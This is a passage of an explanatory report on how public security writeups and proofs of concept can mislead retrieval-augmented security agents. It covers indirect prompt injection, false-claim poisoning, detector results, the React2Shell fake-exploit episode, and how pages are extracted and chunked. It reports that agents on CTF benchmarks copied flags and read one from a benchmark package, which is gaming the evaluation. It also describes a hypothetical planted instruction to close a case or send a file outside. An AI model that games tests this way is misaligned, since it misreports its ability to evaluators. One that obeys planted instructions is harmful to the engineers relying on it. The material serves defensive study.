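# Poisoned Text in Retrieval Systems That Index Public Security Writeups

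## What these retrieval systems are and how outside text can mislead them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document collection for text relevant to a question and gives the best matches to a language model along with the question. Security teams use RAG because new vulnerabilities keep becoming public, and a model has little information about those that surfaced after its training ended. Much of the collection comes from the open web, from sources such as exploit analyses, solutions to security puzzles, vendor advisories, and code repositories. Anyone can publish this kind of material, so an attacker can get text to the model without breaking into a system. A poisoned document is a page that someone publishes to mislead the systems that retrieve it, using false claims, planted instructions, or both.

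### Models, context and retrieval

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more, piece by piece, using patterns learned from a large body of writing. Training stores those patterns in the model's numerical parameters, which normally stay fixed afterwards. Newer information has to be supplied in the context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces an answer or chooses an action. A typical context contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, the conversation so far and any documents the software has fetched.

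These parts deserve different amounts of trust, but the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens (words and word fragments). Software can put labels around a fetched page, but the model receives those labels as text too. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of how to detect malicious instructions, attributes the problem to the design of the models, which have no hard barrier between instructions and data. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the same weakness as a merging of the data and instruction channels.

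Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced RAG under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), using a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia split into 21 million passages. They could update the system's information without retraining by replacing this collection. That also helps attackers, because anyone who can change the collection could use it to change the answers.

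Current systems work in roughly five stages: collect, index, retrieve, read, and act. A collector fetches pages from chosen sources. An indexer cuts each page into chunks, the units that the system stores and retrieves, and turns each chunk into a list of numbers that places it near texts of similar meaning. A well-designed indexer also records each chunk's provenance, which covers who published the text, where, when, and what has happened to it since. For each question, the retriever quickly picks candidate chunks from the whole collection. Many systems then add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and each candidate together and reorders the candidates by a more precise score. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 152 papers, describes this two-pass search as a compromise between speed and accuracy. The software then pastes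 the top few chunks into the context, and the model reads them and writes an answer or picks an action.

A system is an agent if it picks actions. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe how agents work in a loop in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. The software sends the context to the model, and the model's output names a tool to run, such as a web search. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs a final answer. A security agent is a language model that does security work in several steps, using tools such as a shell for running commands or a web client.

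Misleading text can do more harm in this loop than in a plain question-answering system, where it spoils one answer and a person may still catch the error. An agent keeps the passage in its context while the model chooses its next commands. *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026), a study of security agents that retrieve public writeups, points out that a retrieved page can determine which line of attack an agent tries first and which one it drops.

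### What the agents search

Much of the material concerns CVEs. A CVE is a publicly catalogued software vulnerability, or its identifier; the Log4Shell flaw of 2021, for example, is CVE-2021-44228. The CVE Program's *Terminology* page marks the bare abbreviation as ambiguous because people use it for the identifier, the record, the list and the programme itself. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the identifiers and publish the records, each within its own area of responsibility. The catalogue has one record per vulnerability, which OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* explains is meant to let professionals be sure they are discussing the same issue. People searching for a given flaw therefore tend to type the same string, which makes it easier for anyone to get a page into their results.

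A vulnerability record identifies and describes a flaw, but it often doesn't explain how an attack works in practice or whether a particular configuration is exposed. People look for that in other sources, such as advisories, proofs of concept and writeups. An advisory is a notice, usually from the vendor or a security organisation, about which versions have the flaw and what to do about it. A proof of concept (PoC) is code published to show that someone can exploit the vulnerability. A writeup is a public account of how a vulnerability works or how somebody solved a security challenge.

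Many of those challenges are capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs). The organisers build a deliberately vulnerable program and hide a secret string, the flag, in it. Whoever recovers the flag solves the challenge. CTFs started as teaching material and competition, and researchers now also use them to test agents because success is easy to check. In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) tested agents on CTFs with deceptive material added. They acknowledge as a limitation that the challenges are constructed puzzles with artificial flags and differ considerably from production systems.

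### False claims and planted instructions

In this invented case, a company runs a web server program called Quillserve with its default settings. Two days after a vulnerability in Quillserve becomes public, an engineer asks a security agent whether an attacker could exploit it on the company's server. The agent's search returns several pages, including a stranger's writeup. The writeup describes the flaw correctly and walks through the affected code, but it also says that a built-in guard, active by default, stops the attack, when Quillserve has no such guard.

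The details are made up, but the pattern follows real experiments. Park and colleagues gave agents writeups about real CVEs that contained similar false claims, including one about a fabricated input-cleaning function in Jenkins, a program that automates software builds.

A false claim like this corrupts the evidence. The page contains no instructions, so the agent continues the task the engineer gave it, but with false information among its materials. Such claims can also appear outside writeups. Golinelli and colleagues give the example of a forged log entry that marks a problem as already fixed. An agent that trusts the entry may drop its investigation without being told to stop.

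Now suppose the stranger had left the facts alone and added a line telling any model that read the page to close the case or send a file to an outside address. This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone places an instruction in third-party content so that a model reading the content will follow it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it on Bing's chatbot, among other systems. The attacker is trying to take over the task itself. The attack can work because the stranger's line and the engineer's request are in the same sequence of tokens, and the model has to infer from the wording and the labels which to obey.

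A single page can contain both a false claim and an instruction, and sources differ on where to draw the line between the two threats. *ToxicRAG* (2026) and *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), both about false evidence, treat prompt injection as a related but separate threat. NIST lists knowledge base poisoning as a technique of indirect prompt injection. Choi and colleagues also use the term broadly, to include false data presented as trusted data. The narrower definition, which requires an injection to contain an instruction, is more helpful for evaluating protection, because a control that stops planted instructions can be nearly useless against false claims.

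### Why one defence can miss the other kind

In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) trained a small model that sits between the retriever and the main model, reads the question and the retrieved text together, and flags malicious instructions. It caught 99.4% of the attacks in Rai's own test set and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the harmless texts. It caught only two (0.7%) of 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack that uses fluent false statements and no instructions.

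The same small model had caught 14.3% of those passages before its special training, so learning to spot instructions seems to have made it worse at noticing falsehoods. Rai attributes this to the training, which tuned the detector to the surface form of injected instructions. This is consistent with another of Rai's tests, in which the detector still caught 98.7% of the planted instructions with the user's question blanked out, so it was mostly recognising what such text looks like. The sentence about Quillserve's guard looks like any other sentence in a writeup. The 99.4% probably overstates the detector's ability, since a single generator produced both the training and the test examples, but that doesn't account for the 0.7%.

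This weakness doesn't seem limited to very small models. Choi and colleagues found a similar gap in much more elaborate defences for agents. Planted instructions succeeded against those defences only 0.0% to 0.7% of the time, but attacks that disguised false data as trusted metadata succeeded up to 50% of the time. In one such attack, a comment on a code repository appears to come from the project's maintainer. Forging an author's name is a special case, so the 50% shouldn't be read as a rate for ordinary false claims. But ordinary false claims can get past these defences for the same reason. The defences are designed to stop agents from treating data as instructions, and false data can mislead an agent that treats it only as data.

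Defences against false claims mostly look for disagreement. *DenialRAG* (2026) describes several. TrustRAG removes passages that conflict with the other results or with the model's own knowledge, AstuteRAG has the model reconcile the passages with what it already knows, and RobustRAG splits the passages into groups, gets an answer from each and takes a vote. An instruction at the foot of an otherwise accurate page may not contradict anything, in which case a consistency check would miss it. Voting might do better, since an instruction in one group would sway only that group's answer. These last two points are inferred from how the defences work, and it would be useful to test them.

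### What the attacker can and cannot do

In this report, the attacker can publish to public sources but has no access to the model, the index or the user's session. Park and colleagues assume nearly the same attacker, who writes pages in advance, posts them to repositories, blogs or forums, and relies on agents finding them during normal work. NIST calls the ability to modify material that a model will take in while it is running "resource control", and lists control of the training data, the model's parameters and the queries as separate capabilities. Someone who hijacks a vendor's account or gets inside the company's network is a stronger attacker.

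*RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) puts the effect on the collection formally. If D is the original collection and D_poi is the set of poisoned documents, the system afterwards searches

D′ = D ∪ D_poi.

The union sign means that this attacker can add documents but can't remove or edit anyone else's. If the collection already holds a correct advisory about Quillserve, the false writeup has to compete with it. Two days after disclosure, though, the collection may hold little other material about the vulnerability.

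The formula also assumes that the attacker can put documents straight into the collection. Someone who can only publish depends on the operator's collector to fetch the page. Experiments often skip this stage for good reason, since nobody should seed the live web with false security advice. Park and colleagues put their poisoned writeups into a private copy of a knowledge base and, where necessary, held back the correct writeups that would have competed with them. Their results are about what happens once a page is in the index.

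### The steps between a page and harm

For the stranger's writeup to hurt the company, five things have to happen in order.

1. Publication: the stranger gets the page onto a public site, and it stays up long enough for a collector to find it.
2. Collection: the agent's operator gathers from that site, and the chunk with the false claim makes it into the index.
3. Ranking: for the engineer's actual question, the retriever and any reranker place that chunk among the few that enter the context.
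4. Acceptance: the model relies on the claim about the guard, even though other evidence may be available. With a planted instruction, the equivalent is that the model follows it.
5. A consequential action: the agent reports that the server is safe, and the company postpones the patch. An omission counts here. In other cases the action might be a command that the agent runs by itself.

According to Mu and colleagues, a poisoned text must both resemble the question closely enough for the retriever to pick it and mislead the model once retrieved. These are the third and fourth steps. The other steps depend less on the page's wording and more on where the operator collects text and what the agent is allowed to do.

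Since each step needs the one before it, the chance of harm from one question is a product:

P(harm) = P(published) × P(collected, if published) × P(ranked, if collected) × P(accepted, if ranked) × P(acted on, if accepted).

As a made-up example, if publication is certain and each later step succeeds half the time, about 6% of such questions end in harm. A defender who reliably blocks any one step brings that figure close to zero. But the stranger writes the page only once, and it has another chance to work each time an agent asks about the same flaw.

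Published success rates usually cover only part of this chain. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the system gives the answer or takes the action that the attacker chose. The poison adoption rate, which Park and colleagues use, is the share of trials in which an agent's strategy depends on a claim found only in the poisoned document. In some of their trials they gave the poisoned writeup directly to the agent, so an adoption rate of 100% there means that the fourth step always succeeded, but it does not measure the first three. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* treats the presence of an injected instruction and the success of an attack as separate events, so detecting an instruction in a page does not show that any model would follow it.

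## Why security agents read public writeups, and who can publish them

Operators let agents read pages written by strangers because they expect this to help the agents solve more problems. Researchers have tested that expectation mostly on capture-the-flag challenges, where they can check whether an agent succeeded by whether it found the flag. The results range from large improvements to slight declines, and some of the improvement may come from agents finding a published solution to the exact challenge they were given.

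### What a library of writeups adds

In *CRAKEN*, Shao, Xi and colleagues (2025) added retrieval to D-CIPHER, a system in which a planner model divides a challenge into tasks and passes each one to an executor model. They gathered 1,298 writeups from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where people share code, models and datasets. They tested the agent on NYU CTF Bench, which has 200 challenges from past CSAW competitions, and kept all CSAW writeups out of the library so that the agent couldn't look up the solutions.

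CRAKEN searches whenever the planner hands over a task. It turns the task into a query, fetches matching chunks and has a model grade them for relevance. If the chunks fail, it rewrites the query and tries again. Once they pass, a model writes a short hint from them. One check then compares the hint with the chunks to catch anything the model made up, and a second tests whether the hint answers the query. The executor receives the hint, or nothing if the system runs out of attempts.

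Only 43.8% of the retrieved documents passed the relevance grade, and 72.7% of the drafted hints failed the comparison with their sources. But none of these checks tests whether the writeup is correct, so a hint that accurately repeats a false claim could pass them all.

The table gives the share of the 200 challenges that each model solved.

| Model | Without retrieval | With the writeup library |
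|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17.5% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

With retrieval, three models solved more challenges and two solved fewer. Out of 1,000 pairings of model and challenge, the five models together solved 127 without retrieval and 129 with it. The best result was 22%, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached when the system also searched a graph of linked concepts. It solved six more challenges than it did with no library, but a gain of this size could be chance. Shao and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more from retrieval, but their results only partly support this. GPT-4.1 did better than GPT-4o without the library, but adding the library reduced its total by four.

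The contents of the library seem to matter as much as having one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 19.0% of the challenges with no retrieval. When Shao and colleagues replaced the writeups with 4,656 code snippets, it solved 17.5%. It solved 16.0% with 135 attack payloads and 15.5% with all three collections together. Nobody had planted anything in those collections, so unhelpful text alone may have lowered the score.

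Where retrieval did help, it sometimes worked by analogy. Of the agents compared, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet with CRAKEN solved a challenge involving a broken version of the RC4 cipher. The library had no solution to that challenge, but it had writeups about related mistakes in other ciphers, and the hint explained how those mistakes might apply.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, give a different reason for using retrieval. They drew 1,996 technical points from writeups and tested models on each one twice, with and without multiple-choice options. GPT-4o got 88% of the multiple-choice questions right but only 51% of the open ones. Five undergraduate-level players, tested on a sample, got 63% and 33%. Ji and colleagues infer that the models learned most of the techniques in training but often fail to match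 the right one to the situation, so a retrieved writeup would mainly remind a model of a technique it already knows.

They built an agent, CTFAgent, around that idea. They began with more than 10,000 writeups from CTFtime, a site that tracks competitions and collects solutions, and kept 1,084, each with at least 30 lines of text, no images or outside links, and a section describing the challenge. GPT-4 then condensed each writeup into up to two entries giving a situation, a method and an example input, and a second model discarded entries that didn't match their writeup. As in CRAKEN, this step checks that the summary is faithful to the writeup but doesn't check whether the writeup is correct.

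CTFAgent searches at two points. When it reads a challenge's code, it searches with that code and returns the two closest entries, which suggest what kind of vulnerability to look for. Later, when the model proposes an attack, CTFAgent searches with the proposal and returns advice on carrying it out.

Retrieval helped this agent much more. With GPT-4 Turbo as the model, adding retrieval raised the number of challenges CTFAgent solved from 59 to 73 out of 100 on Intercode-CTF, an easier test set, and from 13 to 18 out of 200 on NYU CTF Bench. The paper's headline improvements, 85% and more than 120%, are larger because they compare CTFAgent with earlier agents and so include the effect of its better tools, such as live network sessions and a program that turns compiled software back into readable code. On the harder set, the agent with retrieval but without those tools solved eight challenges,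 the same as the earlier agent, possibly because it couldn't carry out the hints it retrieved.

Ji and colleagues' library may have held solutions to the test challenges, which could also help explain the gap between 14 extra challenges in 100 and the four to six in 200 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained with CRAKEN. Both test sets come from well-known public competitions, and the library was filtered only by length, images and structure, which does not remove writeups of the test challenges. If some solutions were in the library, part of the gain would come from looking them up.

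### Solving a challenge or looking it up

In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) gave D-CIPHER a web search tool and ran it on the 180 NYU CTF Bench challenges they could use, with three models and up to three attempts per challenge. The solve rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%.

The logs contained 71 cases classed as cheating. In 63, the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it found and followed a public writeup. In one case, the agent installed a software package for working with the benchmark, loaded it, and read the flag directly from it.

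Across the three models, the rise in the solve rate amounts to about 62 extra solves. The 71 logged cases are enough to account for all of them, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because some of the attempts may have failed and others may have been on challenges the agent could solve anyway.

Besides finding old solutions through search, a model may have seen them in training. To test for this, Lee and colleagues entered agents without the search tool in five live competitions in 2025, whose challenges had not been published before. The agents solved 6.3% of these challenges, against 14.4% of the old ones. CTFtime ratings suggest that the two sets of challenges were about equally hard overall, but the ratings are coarse, and Lee and colleagues call the comparison suggestive.

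They also tried telling the models not to use prior knowledge of the challenge, which cut the solve rate for two models from 13.6% to 9.7%. That result is harder to interpret because instructing the models to rely only on their own reasoning may also have suppressed ordinary, useful knowledge.

Copied answers ruin a test of an agent's skill, but an engineer dealing with a known vulnerability wants the agent to find the published answer. Relying on published answers also exposes the agent to bad pages. A competition server rejects a wrong flag immediately, but no server checks an answer about whether Quillserve's default settings are safe, so an error might come to light only after an attack.

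All of these figures come from models released in 2024 and 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the solve rates are out of date, and how much a current model gains from a library of writeups is unknown. A model that is better at recalling the right technique needs fewer reminders, which should shrink the benefit that Ji and colleagues measured. But it may also be better at ignoring irrelevant chunks and adapting a solution to a different problem, in which case retrieval would hurt it less and help it more.

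### Vulnerabilities newer than the model

Security agents most clearly need retrieval when a vulnerability becomes public after their model's training data ends. According to Lee and colleagues, GPT-4.1's knowledge ends in June 2024. React2Shell, a severe flaw in the web software React, became public in December 2025, so GPT-4.1 can't recall which versions of React have the flaw, however well it reasons.

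A capable agent could study the vendor's patch instead of writeups and try to work out what it fixes. Security researchers do this routinely, but it takes time and can go wrong, as it did for many experienced people with React2Shell.

Shao and colleagues use the training cut-off as one of their two main arguments for CRAKEN, but their experiment doesn't test it. The challenges date from 2017 to 2023, and at least two of the models they used had training data running into 2024, so the measured gains come from a setting where the argument hardly applies. The cut-off is still the best reason for retrieval, and a strong one. The difficulty is that the model's training data contains nothing about a new vulnerability to check a false page against, and few correct pages may exist yet.

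### Who can publish, and who checks

On GitHub, anyone with an account can create a repository, put a CVE number in its name and describe it as an exploit. *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub* (Baines, 2025) says that almost nobody moderates or cleans up this material. Baines works at VulnCheck, which tracks exploits and sells data about them. Most checking happens after publication, when someone complains. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026), also from VulnCheck, reports that GitHub has removed almost every repository the company flagged, usually within a week. A collector that runs every night would still have fetched the page several times by then.

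People can post security writeups without giving their real names. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researcher Behind 'Exploitarium' Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits* describes a pseudonymous researcher who put more than 30 exploits on GitHub in 2026 without first telling the maintainers of the affected projects, which included the Linux kernel, PHP and the VLC player. An operator who excluded all anonymous sources would miss material like this, which may be the first public account of a flaw.

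Challenge writeups are more scattered. The pages that agents fetched in Lee and colleagues' logs were on CTFtime, team blogs, personal sites and GitHub. On a personal blog, the author is usually the only person who checks the content, and can change a page at any time, even after someone else has reviewed it.

Strangers can't easily alter official vulnerability records or exploit databases that review their entries. Only CVE Numbering Authorities can publish the official records, and VulnCheck's staff review each repository by hand before adding it to XDB, the company's public exploit database.

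A stranger's page can still arrive through a more respectable source. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, found that some vulnerability aggregators had linked to PoCs that weren't genuine. Peterson adds that many commercial security products take in GitHub PoCs without validating or filtering them. An operator who never collects from GitHub may therefore still receive PoCs from it through these products.

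### How much of the supply is bad

The largest count discussed here comes from VulnCheck, whose team reviewed about 20,000 public exploits and analyses in 2025 and about 17,800 more by mid-August 2026. GitHub supplies 14% to 20% of the exploit code the company tracks in a given year. The team accepted around 51% of the GitHub exploits over the past couple of years and about 45% in 2026 so far.

The 55% rejection rate is a poor estimate of how many pages would mislead an agent, because a rejected repository can be accurate. According to Peterson, the most common reason for rejection is that the repository contains no exploit. It might be an empty placeholder, a set of notes, or a script that correctly checks for a vulnerability without exploiting it. The second most common reason is fake code written by AI. The team also rejects malware, code scrambled to make it unreadable, links to paid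 downloads, and forks, which are copies of other people's repositories and can be as accurate as the originals.

It could be too high or too low. Someone looking for working code can dismiss a repository that has only a text summary. But a retrieval system indexes text, and a long summary with the CVE number in its title looks like a good match for a question about that CVE. Many of the repositories without exploits are AI-generated summaries of this kind.

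Peterson describes a repository about a 2026 flaw in libssh2, a library for encrypted connections. Its description page restated the official CVE entry at much greater length. Its code could not reach the flaw, because that requires a particular cipher and the code used no encryption. A reader who didn't know about the cipher requirement might have found the repository convincing.

The drop from 51% to 45% fits the company's impression that AI-generated material is increasing. But this is one team's judgement of one site. VulnCheck also began recording reasons for rejection only after a surge of such material in 2025, so there are no earlier records of the reasons to compare.

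Bad PoCs can waste experts' time even without fooling them. In *The PoC Pollution Problem*, h0wdy and hrbrmstr (2025) describe two cases from the same week at GreyNoise, a company that monitors attack traffic across the internet. In the first, h0wdy had to write a detection rule for a flaw in a Cisco product. The original research covered two related flaws but didn't make clear which CVE number belonged to which flaw. A search on GitHub turned up PoCs that sent a different kind of request to a different address on the device. They looked wrong to h0wdy, and researchers at VulnCheck confirmed that they were. Without their help, h0wdy writes, the detour could have taken a full day.

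The second case began with captured traffic rather than a public page. In that traffic, h0wdy found an attack on another Cisco product that used a different address from the published exploit. The original writeup mentions that address in passing, in a sample of the product's configuration, which may be where the attacker or the attacker's AI model got it. The researchers who published the writeup confirmed that the attack couldn't work.

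So attackers are using broken exploits too. Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers* reports that in December 2025 Amazon's cloud division also saw many attackers trying public PoCs that don't work in practice. This weakens one of GreyNoise's recommendations, to start from recorded attacks because they are more reliable than published code, since a recorded attack may have failed.

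VulnCheck and GreyNoise both sell curated security data, so they have a commercial reason to describe free data as polluted. They also attribute particular pages to AI largely because of their style, such as emojis, padding and polished documentation around broken code. Their reports of specific technical errors are easier to trust because other researchers can check them. For React2Shell, the person who discovered the flaw is also a source independent of both companies.

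### React2Shell, 3 to 10 December 2025

React is a widely used library for building websites. Lachlan Davidson found that an attacker could, without logging in, run code on servers that used some of React's newer features. He reported this to Meta on 29 November 2025. On 3 December the React team and Vercel, which makes the popular React-based framework Next.js, disclosed the flaw and released patches. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.

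Davidson held back the technical details to give people time to patch, which is normal practice. The public therefore knew how serious the flaw was before anyone had published a reliable account of how it worked. This was hard to work out from the patch, which ran to about 700 lines and combined the real fix with many unrelated changes, according to *Red Herrings and AI Slop Debunking React2Shell Misinformation*, an analysis by the security company Miggo. Researchers pursued suspicious-looking code that had nothing to do with the flaw. Many early proofs of concept ran only because the people who wrote them had imitated parts of a server instead of testing against a real one.

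According to Baines, the first wave of exploits was almost entirely useless and AI-generated. *Reacting to Shells* (Black, 2025), another VulnCheck analysis, describes one repository that was among the first to appear and one of very few that looked plausible. Its description presented the code as a real, working PoC. Security companies based detection signatures on the code, and other researchers copied it. The description now says the repository was a research project driven by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but the repository carried no such warning at the time.

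Davidson posted a warning at 03:25 UTC on 4 December. The circulating PoCs worked only if a website's developers had deliberately given visitors access to dangerous functions, but the real flaw did not require this. Davidson was worried that someone could run one of these PoCs against a vulnerable server, see it fail, and conclude that the server was safe. The invented writeup about Quillserve would cause the same mistake, but these PoCs could cause it without an attacker.

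A researcher using the name maple3142 published a working PoC on the afternoon of 4 December, which Davidson estimates was around 30 hours after disclosure. Davidson released the original PoCs several hours later. According to Baines, developers immediately began building on code that worked.

In a note at 20:55 UTC that day, Davidson praised several new scanners but pointed out that some hosting providers had added protections inside the running software. A scanner could therefore correctly identify a vulnerable version on a server that an attacker could no longer exploit.

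Developers kept publishing refinements through the weekend of 6 and 7 December. Trend Micro, another security company, recorded a surge in attacks between 5 and 8 December. By noon on 10 December, VulnCheck had accepted 128 GitHub exploits for React2Shell and blocked 127.

Trend Micro's *CVE-2025-55182* is less favourable, counting about 145 PoCs and finding that most don't trigger the flaw. The two companies probably used different criteria for a valid PoC. For example, VulnCheck accepted at least one entry that tests for the flaw without taking over the server. Any figure for the share of bad PoCs depends heavily on these criteria.

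These accounts concern human analysts, but an agent searching GitHub that night would have found the same pages. A collector that ran on the evening of 3 December would have stored exploits that were nearly all wrong. By 10 December, about half of the available exploits were usable. If the collector didn't revisit the pages it had stored, its index would have kept the early errors even after people corrected or removed the originals.

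Comparing several pages might not have helped much in the first hours either. Several repositories matched because other researchers had copied the prominent fake. A system that relied on majority agreement could have counted those copies as independent support.

### Careless error and deliberate deception

Most of the bad material in the React2Shell episode seems to have come from haste. Some people misread a confusing patch, and others published whatever an AI model produced. Peterson thinks people who publish fake PoCs often want attention or a résumé item, though some want to spread disinformation. A reviewer usually can't tell from the page which of these reasons applies.

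Deliberate deception is easier to recognise when the code contains malware. VulnCheck once found a copy of its own scanner for a flaw in Juniper network equipment. Somebody had added a few lines that downloaded and ran a malicious program. Outright malicious repositories are a small part of what the company reviews, but they turn up regularly.

Academic researchers have studied malicious PoCs for several years. In *Beyond the Surface* (2022), El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya pointed out that a PoC on a public site is not guaranteed to come from a trustworthy source or do what it is supposed to do. In *SecurePoC* (2025), they presented a tool to help analysts identify malicious ones.

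Attackers have continued to hide malware in fake exploits. Expert Insights' *Hackers Hide Password Stealer Malware In PoC Exploit Code* (2026) describes a campaign in which fake exploits for products from Fortinet, Ivanti, Check Point and others contained a program that stole passwords. The campaign targeted vulnerability researchers and penetration testers, who often rush to build and test detections after a serious vulnerability is disclosed.

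These attackers wanted someone to run their code, which could happen even if the description of the vulnerability was entirely accurate. A security agent with a shell could run the malware, just as a person could, if it tried the exploit to test it. An agent that only reads would be safe from the malware but still exposed to any false claims on the page.

These counts show that bad security information is easy to publish, that a great deal of it exists, and that some has reached professional products within hours. None of them covers the attack that matters most here, in which someone publishes a false writeup to mislead the models that retrieve it. How often this happens is unknown, and the evidence on whether deliberately false writeups mislead agents comes from controlled experiments.

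The difference in motive also affects how well today's reviewing would catch deliberately poisoned writeups. VulnCheck and GreyNoise catch many bad PoCs because careless authors leave obvious signs, such as padded descriptions, code that can't reach the flaw, and tests that run only against a mock server. Someone who set out to deceive could avoid all of these by copying a good writeup and changing one sentence.

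## How a web page is collected, divided, scored and ranked

A writeup with one false sentence goes through the same steps as an accurate one. Software fetches the page, reduces it to text, cuts the text into chunks and scores each chunk for relevance to the question. No step in a standard pipeline checks whether the page is accurate, and several discard details that would help a reader judge it.

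### Fetching the page

A crawler collects pages in advance. It starts from a list of addresses, downloads each page, follows the links its rules allow and saves the pages for indexing. With live search, the agent queries a search engine during its task and opens some of the results.

The collection software saves a copy of the page as it stood at one moment. A person looking at an exploit on GitHub can also open the edit history, read complaints from other users and see what else the account has published. The software collects none of this unless its operator has set it up to do so. It may also miss text that appears only after a login or after the page's scripts have run. The page's address and the time of the fetch are easy to record at this stage, but hard to work out later from a chunk alone.

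### Turning the page into text

An HTML page mixes the article with menus, advertisements and links to other stories. An extractor is a program meant to keep only the main content. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compared three common extractors on pages gathered for training language models. jusText often dropped code blocks, probably because it treats common words like "the" as a sign of prose. Trafilatura kept some of the code but ran lines together and removed the indentation. When the same quality filter was applied to each extractor's output, 61% of the pages that passed in at least one version passed in only one. A retrieval system may filter less strictly and would then probably lose fewer pages, but its extractor can still affect what ends up in the index.

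Extraction can also damage tables, which vendors often use to list affected versions. In the samples that Li and colleagues inspected, jusText generally removed tables, Resiliparse sometimes merged columns, and Trafilatura sometimes lost the contents of cells. An advisory with merged columns might list version numbers without showing which are vulnerable and which contain the fix.

*AICC* (Ma, Qiu et al., 2025) tested text extractors on 545 pages rich in code, tables and formulas. On a scale where 1 means that the extracted code matches the original exactly, Trafilatura scored 0.13 and Resiliparse 0.06. The paper's own extractor, which uses a small language model to label each block of the page, scored 0.91. The low scores may exaggerate how much code disappears, since Resiliparse often loses only the markers that show where a code block starts and ends. But without those markers, a model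 may not be able to tell a command the page's author quotes from one the author recommends.

Whether an extractor keeps the author and date depends partly on what its designers count as content. The scoring guide in *ReScraper* (2026) counts bylines as content. Ma and colleagues told their annotators to keep author information for academic papers but leave out automatically generated details such as timestamps, so an extractor could drop the date and still score perfectly on their benchmark. In one of their examples, Trafilatura lost the title and author of a dissertation. Without a date, a vulnerability analysis written before the patch can look current.

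Extraction may also remove corrections and warnings. The *ReScraper* guide treats user comments as main content on forums and question-and-answer pages, which suggests that a comment pointing out an error in a blog post could be removed. Ma and colleagues' extractor removes HTML "aside" elements, which some sites use for warning boxes, before its model labels the page. Other extractors may keep text that a browser would hide from visitors, which gives attackers a place to plant instructions.

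PDF files cause different problems because they mostly record where each character sits on the page. The software has to infer the reading order, and mistakes can mix the text of two columns or put a footer in the middle of a sentence. Mu and colleagues name DeepDoc, MinerU and Docling as prominent tools for parsing PDFs. In both formats, the text in a terminal screenshot is indexed only if the pipeline also extracts text from images.

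The operator has to decide which files in a code repository to index. An index of only the descriptions leaves out the code that might contradict them. Such an index would have hidden the problem with the libssh2 repository, where the code could not reach the described flaw. If the indexer stores every file separately, the exploit script is separated from any warning in the description.

### Cutting the text into chunks

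Chunks are usually no longer than a few hundred tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*. Mu and colleagues describe chunk size as a trade-off, because a large chunk can obscure its main idea and a small one can split an idea between chunks.

The simplest method cuts the text at a fixed length. *Evaluating Chunking Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Academic Texts* (2026) used 150-word chunks, each sharing 15 words with the next. Recursive chunking divides large sections at natural breaks, such as paragraphs, until the pieces are small enough. Semantic chunking compares adjacent sentences and cuts where the topic seems to change.

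A fixed cut can fall in the middle of a sentence or paragraph and split it. Overlapping the chunks helps, but in *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026), overlap doubled the size of the index and meant that a search could return two chunks from the same part of a document. If only five chunks fit in the context, one page could then take up two of the five places.

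Chunking can also turn an honest page into a misleading one. Suppose someone had published an early React2Shell proof of concept with a note at the top saying that the code was only an example and worked only on sites whose developers had exposed dangerous functions. Splitting the page into 150-word chunks would probably separate the note from the code. An agent that retrieved only the code could make the mistake Davidson warned about and take a failed exploit as a sign that the server was safe. Recursive chunking would help if the note and the code were in the same short section. Shao and colleagues used a much larger chunk size in CRAKEN, 4,096 with an overlap of 100, which makes separation less likely but puts more unrelated text into each chunk.

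A chunk can also be separated from the text that names its subject. Anthropic's example is a sentence from a financial filing that reports 3% revenue growth without naming the company or quarter. In a security writeup, "The default configuration is not affected" might appear several paragraphs after the product and version. Anthropic's remedy is to have a language model read the whole document and write 50 to 100 tokens of background for each chunk, which the system adds to the chunk before indexing it. In Anthropic's tests, including the background in the vectors cut the share of relevant chunks missing from the top 20 from 5.7% to 3.7%. Adding it to a keyword index as well cut the share to 2.9%.

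The tests covered code, fiction and scientific papers rather than vulnerability reports, but the method should suit writeups because product names and versions matter in them. It wouldn't help against a false page, since the model writes the background from that page and would probably repeat its framing.

Another approach, late chunking, runs the embedding model over a long stretch of text before dividing it. *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) explains that each chunk's vector then retains information from the surrounding text. This makes the chunk easier to find, but the model that answers the question still receives only the chunk's own text.

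### Scoring by words

Many systems store each chunk twice, in a keyword index and as a vector. The keyword index lists the chunks that contain each word. Park and colleagues built their test system this way, indexing 8,651 security writeups with SQLite's text search for keywords and a database called Qdrant for vectors.

The usual formula for keyword scoring is BM25. *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) uses it for a security question-answering system in this form:

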